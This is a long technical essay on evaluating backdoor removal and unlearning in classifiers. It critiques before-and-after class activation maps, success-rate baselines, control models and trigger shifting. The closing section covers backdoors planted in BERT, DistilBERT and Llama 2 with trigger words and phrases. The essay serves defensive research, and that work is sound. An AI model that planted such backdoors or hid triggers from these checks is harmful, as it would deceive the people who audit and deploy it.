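The unlearning would have closed nearly the whole gap if a control network had a ratio of 0.6, and 68% of it if the control's ratio were close to zero. Hoang planted the square, so Hoang could easily have trained a control by leaving out the 1,500 relabelled photographs. Training the backdoored network had taken only 32 epochs.

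Comparing maps of triggered and clean photographs in the same model is not a substitute for comparing maps before and after the intervention. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images of automobiles and cats, with a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top-left corner of every automobile image and no cat image. The Grad-CAM map peaked at the marker in 100% of the marked test images and in the same place in 92% of images without the marker. A tester who relied on the difference of 8 percentage points might conclude that the marker hardly mattered.

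### What success rate to expect from a repaired model

Hoang describes the final success rate of 5.52% as "well below random baseline (10%)", the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A repaired model should recognise frogs rather than guess, so the right comparison is with a clean model, whose success rate depends on which images the tester counts.

The success rate usually excludes images from the target class, as in *SAGE* (2026), *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) and Aramandla's *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (2024). On CIFAR-10, that leaves 9,000 test images. A clean model with evenly spread mistakes would be expected to have a success rate of 2%, or about 180 images. A rate of 5.52% is 497 images, nearly three times as many.

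Mistakes are not spread evenly across classes, and a network may well mistake birds and ships for airplanes more often than it does frogs. But a clean model would reach 5.52% only if 31% of its mistakes on other classes were "airplane", compared with an even share of 11%. This is possible, and a control model would show whether it happens. Without one, part of the 5.52% could be a remnant of the backdoor.

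Hoang doesn't say whether the count excluded airplanes. If it covered all 10,000 test images, a clean model would score about 10%, mostly from airplanes that it labels correctly. The unlearned network's 5.52%, or 552 images, would then be too low, because the network would recognise at most 55% of airplanes that carry the square, compared with about 82% for a clean model. The square would have become evidence against "airplane", which gradient ascent can easily cause.

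So the same 5.52% suggests either a leftover backdoor or an overcorrection, depending on a detail the paper omits. A figure below 10% isn't a sign of success in either case. A clean model would also be far below 10% on the 9,000 images, and some defences achieve much lower figures. On CIFAR-10, *Beyond Small Patches* reports 3.30% for a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 0.55% for a 7-by-7-pixel one, using a defence that edits the image and leaves the model unchanged.

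A retrained model is a proper control only if its training excluded the trigger. Aramandla treats removing the poisoned examples and retraining as the baseline method, but also tests what happens when a defender finds only some of them. If a defender identifies 80% of 5,000 poisoned photographs, 1,000 stay in the training set. That is two thirds of the number that gave Hoang's network a success rate of 96.51%, so a model retrained on this set might still have a working backdoor. Aramandla also allows retraining to start from an earlier checkpoint, which may already have learned the trigger.

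### A harbour camera that had to stop counting people

Pujol Vidal and colleagues used more than a million thermal images from a camera above a harbour front. Their network outputs a single number, the total count of people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in view. In their hypothetical scenario, a privacy regulator objects to counting people, so the owner has to make the model count only the other three.

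The researchers subtracted the people from every label and tried four ways of updating the original model. One was to fine-tune it on the new labels for three epochs. The other three changed the weights first, then applied the same fine-tuning. Pruning removed the 95% of weights closest to zero, reinitialising replaced those weights with fresh values, and noise injection added random noise to all the convolutional weights. As a control, they trained a model from scratch on the new labels for ten epochs.

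Their maps came from SIDU, a relative of CAM that makes masks from the last convolutional feature maps. SIDU weights each mask by how much the mask changes the output and how distinct it is from the others. The main score was Heatmap Coverage, which is the trigger share calculated with the boxes around people as the region. The table gives this score in thousandths, along with how much of the gap to the control each method closed. The last column applies the same formula to the average counting error, which was 2.04 for the original model and 0.55 for the control.

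| Model | Heat on people | Fall from original | Gap closed, heat | Gap closed, counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.977 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 2.802 | 30% | 43% | 96% |
| Pruned | 2.511 | 37% | 53% | 96% |
| Reinitialised | 2.214 | 44% | 64% | 99% |
| Noise-injected | 1.989 | 50% | 72% | 98% |
| Retrained control | 1.223 | 69% | 100% | 100% |

The control still has 31% of the original's heat on people, so zero is not a realistic target. Noise injection halved the original's heat on people, which is 72% of the reduction needed to match the control. Without the control, a tester would have to compare each figure with the original or with zero, and noise injection would seem only half successful.

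The control shows that none of the four methods made the model fully unlearn human patterns. Even the noise-injected model has 1.6 times the control's share of heat on people, and the fine-tuned model has 2.3 times. The caption to Pujol Vidal and colleagues' opening figure describes an unlearned model that "ignores" human patterns, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that traces remain.

The last column is the best argument in either study for drawing maps. All four methods almost matched the control on counting error, so a tester who looked only at the output would have had little reason to prefer one. The heat on people differs more between them, and it suggests that something from the original training survived the three epochs.

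Looking at the example pictures would not have given this result. The researchers write that the maps of both the original model and the retrained one show significant attention to people, although the retrained model has the lowest coverage of all. Attention Shift, their measure of how much a map has changed, isn't much help either, since it ranks pruning below plain fine-tuning, the reverse of their order by coverage.

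### How firm the harbour result is

A box around a cyclist also contains much of the bicycle, so a model that correctly relies on bicycles will put heat inside boxes marked "human". Heat was 1.7 to 2.3 times as concentrated in all four updated models as in the control on the objects they still had to count. Some of their extra heat on people may therefore be heat on bicycles. Scoring only people on foot would show how much.

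The methods look far better when scored by the coverage of people divided by the coverage of the remaining objects, which is close to Hoang's ratio. This ratio fell partly because heat on the other objects went up, which doesn't show whether people still affect the count. It is 1.02 for the original model, 0.37 for the control, and between 0.26 and 0.41 for the four updated models. Every method therefore closes at least 94% of the gap between the original model and the control, and noise injection ends below the control.

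Xue and colleagues warn about this kind of disagreement. A model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, and a company could report only the test its model passes. A tester should therefore choose the score in advance, as with the layer, and apply it to the control as well.

This control also has limits. The table gives one value for each model, so we don't know how much the control's 1.223 would vary between training runs, and the difference between 2.214 and 1.989 could be chance. The retrained model also saw people during training, in images whose labels didn't count them. The equivalent for the white square would be a network trained on correctly labeled photographs that contain the square. Training discourages such a network from relying on the square. A network that never saw the square gets no such training, so its maps could differ.

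### Cleaning the image instead of the model

In both studies, the researchers changed the weights and kept the images the same. Some defences change the images instead, and their before-and-after maps look just as convincing.

TRIM, the defence in *Beyond Small Patches*, has access only to a model's predictions. It cuts an incoming image into segments, sets aside the largest ones because they are likely to be the subject or the background, and paints over each remaining segment in turn. If painting over a segment changes the predicted class, TRIM marks it as suspicious. It then paints over the marked segments in the original image and gives the result to the model. In one example, a yellow square makes a model label a cassette player "tench". Painting over the square restores the right label, while painting over a mouse, a sheet of paper or the base of a monitor doesn't change the prediction.

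The researchers drew the Grad-CAM maps after the defence, not as part of it. On the purified images, the maps highlighted the object again, so they conclude that TRIM "reinstates clean, human-aligned model reasoning".

That conclusion goes too far, because TRIM never touches the model, and a model with an intact backdoor would also give a normal map once the trigger is gone from the image. The two-channel example makes this exact. Take the original model, in which the trigger channel has a weight of 1.0 for "airplane", and paint over the square on the frog. The trigger channel drops to zero everywhere. Now take a fully repaired model, in which that weight is zero, and leave the square on the frog. Both give the same "airplane" map:

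$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If someone stamps a fresh square on the frog, the corner of the first map returns to 8 and the corner of the second stays at 0. The "after" map in a trigger check must therefore come from an image that still contains the trigger.

The success rate also measures the filter and the model together. TRIM cut it from 97.17% to 3.30% for the 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10. After the defence, the success rate was higher for triggers that vary from image to image, at 16.34%.

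Cleaning the input is still a reasonable defence, and it may be the only one available to a user who can't change the model.

### When the signature was an accident

Attempts to remove accidental signatures show the same confusion. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system* describes software that screens wide-angle photographs of the retina for disease. These photographs often include the patient's eyelids, so the developers added a step that detects and removes such artefacts. They drew Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 for three photographs showing bleeding, yellowish deposits called drusen, or both. The heat was mainly on the eyelids in the original photographs, and more of it was on the lesions in the processed ones. The developers say this "clearly validated" the removal step.

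The maps do suggest, more narrowly, that a retina classifier can focus on eyelids and that it finds the lesions once the eyelids are removed. But a map of a picture without eyelids can't show heat on eyelids, whatever the network has learned. To find out whether training on processed photographs had ended the reliance, the developers would need to test that network on unprocessed ones. Three photographs, all from patients with disease, are also too few to tell how common the problem was.

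*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* comes closer to the right design. Its developers trained models to recognise frontal radiographs, some on the original images and others on images with the printed text removed. The models trained on the originals became significantly less accurate when tested on images without the text. The models trained without text did well whichever way it had been removed. The intervention changed the models, and the main evidence was a change in accuracy. The developers also compared overlap scores as a sign of how much each model relied on the text.

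A map can be very useful for finding the signature before an intervention. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes maps made for an experimental quantum classifier by a method outside the class activation family. In pictures of leopards, a median of 89% of the evidence lay in a border two pixels wide that covered 23% of the area. The leopard pictures turned out to have a dark row along the top edge that other pictures lacked. When the researchers replaced the border with each picture's average colour, accuracy on leopards fell to 10% and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%, which confirmed that the border mattered. They removed the signature by trimming 4% from every side.

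### Training a model to produce a better map

A class activation map can't be an independent check on a model that was trained to produce that map. This problem arises when developers try to remove a model's reliance on an accidental signature by penalising it during training whenever the map highlights the wrong part of the image. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* uses class activation maps in this way to make a classifier less sensitive to how the radiograph is framed.

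In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured how much a model's map and its behaviour can differ. They pasted pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. Each shortcut matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. In the relevant test, they assigned the shortcuts at random, so a model that relied on them would do badly.

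Some of their methods penalised heat outside the clothing or trained the heatmap to match the clothing's outline. These raised the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Another method instead trained the model on additional pictures that showed only the clothing. This reduced reliance on the corner square most clearly, and methods of this type raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked less well for the tint, which stays on the clothing when the background is removed.

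Dembinsky and colleagues guided training with plain gradients of the output, not class activation maps, so their exact figures may not carry over. But *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with class activation maps. On pet photographs where species correlated with background during training, the maps were strongly concentrated, yet the classifiers still depended heavily on the background.

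Hoang's monitoring avoids this problem because the maps were never part of the loss. A practitioner who followed the advice to adjust the settings whenever the highlighted region did not move would partly reintroduce the problem, since the maps would then help decide which model to keep. It is safest to set aside some photographs, and ideally a second mapping method, that are not used to tune the intervention.

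## When the map highlights a region the model does not use

A class activation map can highlight a region that has no influence on the model's answer. In a before-and-after check, this makes a successful repair look like a failure, because the map still highlights the corner with the white square after the square has stopped affecting the answer. The owner may then keep pruning or retraining a model that no longer has a working backdoor, and needlessly reduce its accuracy.

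### Two cells and one feature map

The smallest case is a single feature map with two cells, holding 2 at the top and 6 at the bottom. The network flattens the map, then gives the top cell a weight of 1 and the bottom cell a weight of 0. The class score is therefore 2, whatever number the bottom cell holds. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 0.5 and multiplies both cells by that average, which gives 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, so it highlights the unused cell more strongly.

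Now suppose that the trigger is at the bottom, and that the bottom weight was 1 until an intervention cut it to 0.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (top, bottom) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Class score | 8 | 2 |
| HiResCAM map | 2, 6 | 2, 0 |
| Trigger share, HiResCAM | 75% | 0% |
| Grad-CAM map | 2, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Trigger share, Grad-CAM | 75% | 75% |

The intervention worked perfectly, but Grad-CAM's trigger share didn't change. It can't change in a network with a single channel, because the Grad-CAM map is always a multiple of the feature map. Draelos and Carin make the same point about each channel of a larger network. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, each channel's contribution to the map keeps the proportions of its feature map, and its signs either all stay the same or all flip. An intervention can still change the trigger share by changing the balance between channels, but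 the averaging obscures any change in where a channel matters.

The averaging can even reverse the sign of a cell's contribution. If the intervention overshoots and the bottom weight becomes −0.5, the trigger lowers the score by 3. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.25 and shows 0.5 at the top and 1.5 at the bottom, so the bottom cell looks like the main support for the class.

This error can occur only if the filters still respond to the trigger, which is likely when the owner retrains only the later layers. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, for example, the neurons that fired on the trigger still fired after such retraining.

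### What the guarantee covers

Draelos and Carin's guarantee for HiResCAM requires a network that ends in one fully connected layer, so it doesn't cover VGG-16. The guarantee also covers Grad-CAM when the network has global average pooling before that layer, because HiResCAM and Grad-CAM then produce the same map.

They calculated the distance between each method's map and the locations used by two networks without pooling. For their ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, and HiResCAM's was 0 for every class. The zeros follow from the proof, since the HiResCAM map is itself the record of the locations used. The distances therefore measure how much the two methods' maps differ, not how often someone would draw the wrong conclusion from Grad-CAM.

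In one set of chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a model that was using the right organ.

Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of model. Overlap between the map and the object is not enough, because the model may be using the background, and people can't outline the regions a model uses without already knowing how it works. But a researcher can avoid this problem by building a network that cannot use part of the image, so that any heat in that part is a mistake regardless of how the network uses the rest.

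### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built such a network, a version of VGG-16 in which the bottom 24% of the image cannot affect the prediction. They blocked the connections throughout training. The network is still a reasonably realistic classifier, since it labelled 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

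They made two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For the first set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another photograph of the same kind of animal. For the second, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped them so that one animal was mostly in the unseen strip.

Their score is the size of the map within the strip divided by the size of the whole map, times 100. They measure size as the square root of the sum of squared values, so the score is not the percentage of the heat that falls within the strip. A map with the same heat everywhere would score about 49.

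| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

XGrad-CAM weights the gradients by the feature map's values before averaging them, and Opti-CAM searches for channel weights that keep the class score high when the map is used as a mask.

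Grad-CAM puts less heat in the strip than a flat map would, but still far more than the correct amount of zero. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, do about as badly. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight and apply it at every location, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues identify as the cause of the misplaced heat. Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the class score, does worst and couldn't detect a repair made in the dense layers.

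These images are a hard test because every strip contains part of an animal that the filters detect. In an ordinary photograph with grass at the bottom, the map might highlight that area less. A trigger check is closer to the hard case, because the filters have also learned to detect the trigger.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score because the blocked cells have no connection to the dense layers, so their gradient is zero whatever those layers compute. The guarantee doesn't explain the score, since it doesn't cover a network with three dense layers. After a real intervention, the weights on the trigger's cells will rarely be exactly zero, so HiResCAM could still be wrong about a repaired VGG-16. Its map for this network also leaves blank a large part of the image that affects the prediction.

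### Why random weights produce heat

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can make this mistake before any training. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer after flattening. The linear layer has zero weights for the lower half of the grid, so the network doesn't use that half. All the other weights and the filter values are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at any cell whose image patch isn't completely black, even in the unused half. The lower bound on this value increases with the brightness of the patch and the number of filters.

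This result depends on the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. In a random network, a channel's average weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value of the weighted sum is zero. The ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which raises the expected value above zero. The theorem describes an average over random networks, so an unused cell may well be blank in any one of them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is that a trained network is not random. They cite research showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but the VGG-16 experiment is better evidence that the problem persists after training.

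Neither result carries over directly to networks with global average pooling. These networks give every cell in a channel the same weight, so the linear layer has no separate weights for the lower half to set to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet-like networks to future work. They remark that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but this does not mean that their theorem covers ResNets, because a ResNet pools its feature maps before that layer.

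### Real support that changes nothing

Pooling prevents the averaging error, but the map of a repaired network with pooling can still highlight a harmless trigger. If the trigger adds the same amount to every class score, it does not change the probabilities even though it appears on every class's map.

Fine-tuning can easily leave a model in this state. With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$ on one training photograph is

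$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^c_k} = (p_c - y_c)\,F^k$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the labels add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of a channel's weights. It can only move them closer together or further apart.

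In the two-channel example, the trigger channel's weights are 1.0 for "airplane" and −0.5 for "frog", with an average of 0.25. If fine-tuning removes the backdoor completely by making them equal, they both end at 0.25. Leaving the object channel's weights unchanged for simplicity, the new map for "airplane" is

$$M_{\text{airplane}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The corner still contains 56% of the map's heat, more than twice the 25% expected from its area. But the model now scores "frog" at 2.5 and "airplane" at 0.9 with the square, and at 2.0 and 0.4 without it. The margin is 1.6 either way, so the square no longer affects the probabilities.

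This map accurately reflects the "airplane" score and correctly shows that the network still detects the square. It misleads only if the tester treats it as evidence about the prediction. Subtracting the "frog" map from the "airplane" map gives exactly 0 in the corner, which is another reason to draw the difference map. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would gradually reduce the shared part, but a short repair may end long before it is gone.

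The same effect may help to explain a puzzling experiment. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-34 classifiers to rely on a known change to the image. For each of 100 models, they took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with coin flips, so that the birds were useless for predicting the label. They altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring it. A model that ignored the alteration would average 50% accuracy, and 70% of the models reached more than 95%.

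Nearly all the heat should then fall within the altered region. None of the five heatmap methods tested, including Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the output, did best, with an average of 69% of its heat on regions covering 40% of the image.

ResNet-34 ends in pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the gradients can't explain why Grad-CAM highlights areas outside the altered region at the last convolutional layer. Some of this highlighting may come from cells outside the region whose receptive fields overlap it, and some from features of the bird that add equally to both scores, as the square does in the example above.

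Zhou, Booth and colleagues also warn against concluding too quickly that a model does not use a highlighted region. If a watermark appears only with one label, a model can use its absence as evidence for the other label. A map that highlights an empty corner may then be correct, so they count the place where the watermark would be as part of the relevant region, even in images without one.

### False alarms with hospital tags

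Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran the widest test of false alarms in their work on unknown spurious signals. Their heatmaps tended to mark a hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it. They used radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained both a small network and a ResNet-50, with five runs per condition.

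Their four heatmap methods all work on pixels, and none is a class activation method. Plain gradients show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back through the network.

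They scored each map by its structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, to an ideal map that marked only the signal. They treated values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for images with the tag. In each cell, the first figure is for models that relied on the tag and the second is for normal models.

| Method | Hand radiographs | Knee radiographs | Dogs |
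|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog images, the maps of normal models were almost indistinguishable from those of models that relied on the tag, and with plain gradients the normal models' maps were closer to the ideal. Guided Backpropagation was the best method for marking a tag the model used, but it also marked a tag the model did not use more strongly than any other method did. The blurred background was hard to detect even for a tester who knew about it, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35 in the models that relied on it.

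Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also considered a tester who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. They compared the maps of reliant and normal models on such images, reasoning that very similar maps would give the tester no warning. They conclude that the methods fail here. But for every method except Guided Backpropagation, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, though the maps of two normal models trained separately might differ just as much.

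They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the reliant models a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The only group that clearly rejected the reliant models, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw results from TCAV. This method measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag, affects a class.

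Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave normal models a median of 4, so the false alarms in the similarity scores don't seem to have led people to reject sound models. More often, a heatmap made them hesitant about a bad model without convincing them to reject it.

A trigger check is easier than the task these participants faced, because the tester knows what the signal is and where it sits. False alarms are still a danger, but how great a danger they are with class activation maps is a separate question. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) found that Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the least likely of the methods it tested to highlight unimportant features. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods in a controlled setting where the relevant features are known, also passes Grad-CAM, but only for features that support the class, and only after blurring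 the correct answer to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse maps. Neither result rules out the errors in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' table, which came from a network designed to expose them.

### A classifier that reads heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain much more information about spurious signals than people can see. They also found a weakness in the similarity measures. On simple pictures of shapes with a planted stripe, they compared an ideal heatmap with one made of random noise. The ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965 for how well they marked a known signal. For false alarms, where lower is better, they scored 0.990 and 0.996. These scores are so close that a tester could mistake a useless method for an excellent one.

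The problem may be less severe on photographs, where Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that pairs of unrelated natural images had similarities below 0.005. But a map and its ideal version can both be mostly dark, and matching dark areas raise their structural similarity. Some apparent false alarms on the radiographs may therefore come from these dark areas rather than from heat on the tag. The trigger share avoids this problem because dark areas add nothing to it.

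As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict from a heatmap whether it came from a model that relied on the planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models. They used 70 of each to train the heatmap classifier and the other 30 of each to test it. The score is the heatmap classifier's test accuracy, where 50% is chance.

For a small square in the corner, the accuracy was 80% on one collection of simple shapes and 100% on another. The images most relevant to a trigger check contain the square but belong to a different class from the one it was planted in, and the accuracy on these was 92% and 100%. Even if normal models also put heat on a square, a trained classifier can detect differences between their heatmaps and those of reliant models.

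In the collection where accuracy reached 100%, the classifier succeeded even on images of unrelated classes without the square. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the reliance in those images. They conclude that the information is there but that people often cannot see it.

This only partly contradicts the earlier work. The heatmap classifier learned from 140 models with known answers about one particular signal, whereas someone inspecting a single downloaded model wouldn't know which signal to look for. The pictures were also much simpler than radiographs, and the heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, so the work doesn't test a class activation method. Still, it suggests that a tester who can train many control models could benefit from comparing whole maps statistically as well as checking the heat in one corner.

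### Randomising the weights

Researchers often defend a heatmap method by saying it passed a sanity check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, the parameter-randomisation test. It replaces a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, from the output back towards the image, and redraws the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned, so it is useless for finding faults in the model.

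"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a method's maps change when the model's weights are replaced with random values. It applies the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and to smaller networks. The maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed, and it also passed a related test that compares a normal model with one trained on shuffled labels.

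Guided Grad-CAM failed, which matters for a tester with a VGG-16 model because it found triggers better than plain Grad-CAM in the backdoored VGG-16 models of Lin and colleagues. Some of that success may have come from the trigger's sharp edges, which would still be in the image after the model was repaired. Guided Grad-CAM is therefore a poor choice for a map made after the repair.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later citations suggest. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues measured the change in the maps in several ways, and by one of them, structural similarity on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

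Even a clear pass wouldn't show that a method is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. A program that coloured the image at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass because its picture would change whenever the weights did, but its maps would mean nothing. Grad-CAM also passes the test, yet it highlights the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network can't use.

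Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues intended the weight-randomisation test to rule methods out. A pass shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but others have treated it as evidence that the maps show what the model uses. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its model's maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

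The test also makes too large a change for a before-and-after check. Randomising whole layers destroys nearly everything the network has learned, whereas a good intervention changes as little as possible. A method can respond strongly to randomisation and still miss a small intervention, as Grad-CAM's trigger share does in the two-cell network, where it stays at 75% after the only weight that matters has gone to zero.

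## When the trigger is no longer highlighted but still has an effect

A map can also stop highlighting a trigger that still changes the model's predictions. This is the more dangerous error in a before-and-after check, because the owner will probably stop repairing the model and deploy it. A trigger spread over the whole image may not be highlighted even in the first map, but even a white square in one corner can disappear from the map while still affecting predictions.

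### Evidence against the class

An intervention that pushes a model away from the planted answer can push too far. In the two-channel example, suppose it takes the trigger channel's weight for "airplane" from 1.0 to −0.5 and changes nothing else. The "airplane" map before and after ReLU is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & -4 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

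The "airplane" score for the frog photograph with the square falls from 2.4 to −0.6, and the trigger share falls from 83% to zero. The finished picture is identical to the one from a model whose trigger weight is 0. But the same photograph without the square would score 0.4, so the square now lowers the score by 1.0.

Whether that changes the classifier's answer depends on how the square affects the other classes' scores. If the weight for "frog" is still −0.5, the square lowers the "airplane" and "frog" scores by 1.0 each and doesn't affect the choice between them. But if the square doesn't change the "bird" score, an airplane photograph that scores 0.6 higher for "airplane" than for "bird" will score 0.4 lower once someone adds the square. The classifier will then fail to recognize the airplane, whereas the same trigger used to make it label frogs as airplanes.

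The attack success rate doesn't detect this because it normally leaves out photographs of the target class. On the other photographs, suppression makes the rate unusually low, which looks good, because the model calls fewer frogs airplanes than a clean model would. A rate clearly below the control model's is therefore a warning sign. A tester can check for suppression by adding the square to photographs of airplanes and seeing whether accuracy drops.

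The raw grid, saved before ReLU, shows the −4. If the software returns only the map after ReLU, Selvaraju and colleagues' method is to reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them, so that ReLU keeps the values it would normally discard. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing whatever it highlights should make the model more confident in the class. In this example, the new map has a 4 in the corner and 0 everywhere else.

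Saving the grid early doesn't help with Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM or Score-CAM. None of them uses negative gradients or weights, so they can't produce a negative cell when the feature maps contain no negative numbers, which is usually the case in the last layer.

Even a raw map can fail to show suppression if the trigger lies on top of the object. If the object adds 4 to a cell and the trigger subtracts 4, the cell shows 0. In the raw map of the same photograph without the trigger, the cell shows 4, so subtracting that map gives the trigger's effect, −4.

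### How gradient ascent moves a trigger

So far the weights for the other classes have stayed fixed, but gradient ascent, which Hoang used to unlearn the white square, changes them too. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called *trigger shifting*. The original model classifies any input with the trigger as the target class. After unlearning, it associates the trigger with a different class, so the owner has replaced one backdoor with another.

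With two classes, a shift is hard to avoid because the probabilities add up to 1. Anything that makes "airplane" less likely makes "frog" more likely. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the two-class case, gradient ascent on one class amounts to gradient descent on the other.

The two-channel example shows what happens to the weights. Plain gradient steps on the final layer don't change a channel's average weight, which is 0.25 for the trigger channel. If gradient ascent lowers the weight for "airplane" from 1.0 to −0.5, it must also raise the weight for "frog" from −0.5 to 1.0. The "frog" map for the photograph with the square becomes

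$$M_{\text{frog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model now labels this photograph correctly, by 4.0 to −0.6, so it counts as a success. But an airplane photograph might score 3.0 for "airplane" and 1.0 for "frog". Adding the square would change those scores to 2.0 and 3.0, and the model would label the airplane a frog.

Training on clean photographs at the same time doesn't prevent this, at least not through these weights. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the mean of its feature map, and on a clean photograph a channel that responds only to the square has a mean of zero.

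With more than two classes, the push away from the target spreads over all the others. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* explains the split with the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss for the target class $t$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_t} = p_t - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_c} = p_c \quad (c \neq t)$$

Gradient ascent moves each score in the direction of its derivative, so the target's score falls and every other score rises in proportion to its class's current probability. If the model gives a triggered photograph 90% for "airplane", 6% for "bird" and 2% for "frog", the push towards "bird" is three times as strong as the push towards "frog". That makes "bird" more likely, which strengthens the next push towards it. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that the remaining classes compete until the trigger is connected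 to one of them.

The outcome isn't always bad, because the animal is still in the picture and the runner-up will often be the right answer. If the square raises the scores of all the other classes equally, it only suppresses "airplane". A new backdoor appears when the square raises one class's score more than the rest across many different photographs.

### What the text experiments found

Zhao and colleagues worked with text, not images. They planted backdoors in classifiers built on the language models BERT, DistilBERT and Llama 2 7B. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence such as "no cross, no crown", or an unusual sentence structure. To detect shifting, they added the trigger to test texts from every class, including the target class, and compared the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data.

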